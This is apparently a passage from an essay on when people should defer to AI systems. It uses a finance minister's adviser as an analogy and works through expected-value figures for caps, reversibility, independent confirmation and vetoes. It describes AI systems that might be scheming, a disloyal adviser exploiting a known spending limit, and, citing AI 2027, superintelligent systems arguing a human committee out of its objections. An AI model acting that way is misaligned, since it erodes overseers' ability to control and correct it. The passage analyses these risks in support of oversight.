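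Suppose that the governor of her central bank, working from his own data, has established that the emergency is real. Both kinds of adviser would have given the warning in a real emergency, so her doubt returns to 5%. Her risk if she decides alone is 60%, so she should defer. This case has the same recommendation and initial doubt as the previous one and differs only in the source of the comparison.

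Greenblatt likewise says that people might let AI systems argue that deferring to them is safe, but would have to give the argument less weight because the systems might be working against them. The comparison should also cover options the adviser didn't list, including waiting.

The comparison also should not come from the company that sells the adviser. Greenblatt gives the example of AI company leaders who would prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance that AI takes over, to a 20% chance of building it with no risk of takeover. Such leaders might sincerely report that caution was the worse option.

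Delay is an alternative in that debate. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise arrive in the scenario, to 2040. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt are both among its authors, according to a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. If governments could carry out such a plan, AI companies would have less reason to rush into deferring to systems that might be scheming.

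An independent comparison is hardest to get on moral questions. Forethought, a research organisation, argues for handing over decisions to philosophically reflective AI systems on the grounds that they are more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly. This may be true, but a wrong answer to a moral question may never become obvious the way a failed currency defence does, so it would be hard to find out which systems deserved such deference.

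### Limits on what the minister hands over

Suppose there is no such emergency and the earlier figures apply. Following loyal advice about the reserves gains the minister 10 and following disloyal advice loses her 1,000, so with a 5% chance that the adviser is disloyal, deferring loses her 40.5 on average. She could still get some benefit from the adviser by restricting what she hands over.

She could cap the loss by spending at most a tenth of the reserves. The cap makes deference reasonable only if it reduces the possible loss by a larger proportion than the gain. If a tenth of the money brings a tenth of the benefit, she still loses 4.05 on average. If a tenth would calm the market enough to bring 6 of the 10, she gains 0.7 on average. In that case she forgoes 4 whenever the adviser is loyal, and she could forgo more if traders learned of the cap and waited for the money to run out. The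 cap also has to apply to the whole crisis, since ten recommendations to spend a tenth would use up all the reserves.

She could also accept advice only where she can undo the result, such as a rise in interest rates that she can reverse next week. She would then miss all the good advice on steps that she can't reverse. She must also be able to tell that something has gone wrong, and to reverse it without the adviser's help. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might hand decisions back to people even if they were misaligned, provided they were honest about that. The minister would be unwise to count on a disloyal adviser being honest on that point.

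A third option is to keep an independent source for the largest decisions and follow the adviser's recommendation only if that source agrees. Suppose the governor is the source, he endorses 70% of good recommendations and 30% of bad ones, and she decides alone when he disagrees with the adviser.

| Terms | Average result with a 5% doubt | Gain forgone if the adviser is loyal |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice | −40.5 | 0 |
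| Follow it only if the governor agrees | −8.4 | 3 |
| Spend at most a tenth | +0.7 | 4 |
| Spend at most a tenth, and only if the governor agrees | +2.5 | 5.8 |
| Decide alone | 0 | 10 |

The governor blocks most bad advice, but the stakes are so high that he would have to be correct about 84% of the time to justify following the full recommendation. He is more useful when combined with the cap. The figures also depend on him reaching his own view without using the adviser's forecasts.

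The minister should set these limits before a crisis. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from Kokotajlo's team, a human committee formally controls a group of superintelligent systems. Whenever the committee objects to a plan, the systems patiently explain why the objection is wrong, until the committee stops objecting. The systems may have been right every time. But if the minister drops a limit whenever the adviser persuades her to, the limit protects her only against an unpersuasive adviser.

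A fixed limit rules out good advice above it as well as bad, which could be ruinous in a real emergency, where she has a 60% chance of failing alone. She could allow an exception when a source that doesn't depend on the adviser confirms the emergency. A disloyal adviser that knows the limit also knows how much it can get with a single recommendation, which is another reason to apply the limit to the total.

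### Why a veto protects so little

The minister already has a veto, because nobody can spend the reserves without her signature. The veto helps only if she rejects bad recommendations more often than good ones. If she can't tell them apart and rejects one in five at random, her average loss falls from 40.5 to 32.4, but only because she defers less often. Even if she never rejected a good recommendation, she would have to reject at least 81% of the disloyal ones to avoid an average loss, the same share an audit would have to catch.

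She might manage that if she could recognise bad advice. A veto works well against a blunder such as the doctor's 4,000 pills an hour. But an adviser trying to get the reserves spent will avoid recommendations she would see are bad, and it has seen which ones she accepted over three years. Kokotajlo treats the power to veto as a matter of degree. People who hold firm views and work hard on each proposal keep more control over the decision than people who reject only what looks wrong at a glance, and if they work hard enough, they haven't given up any control. The minister can do this for a bond auction but not for the reserves.

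Her ability to use the veto may also decline. A reader of *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argued that people learn to judge difficult work by doing similar work themselves. Reviewing proposals doesn't give them practice in producing options and carrying a decision through under pressure, and their reviews can sound competent long after they have lost the ability to do the work. If the AI performs well, nothing exposes the loss, and maintaining human skills looks like a waste of money. This is an argument rather than a study, but Lange has the same worry.

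The minister could have her staff decide one routine matter in ten without the adviser and rehearse past crises. If they are right 70% of the time and the adviser 90%, the unaided decisions would add about two mistakes per hundred routine matters. The practice wouldn't enable the staff to check the forecast about the reserves, but it would keep the risk of deciding without the adviser low, which would limit how much doubt about the adviser she has reason to accept.
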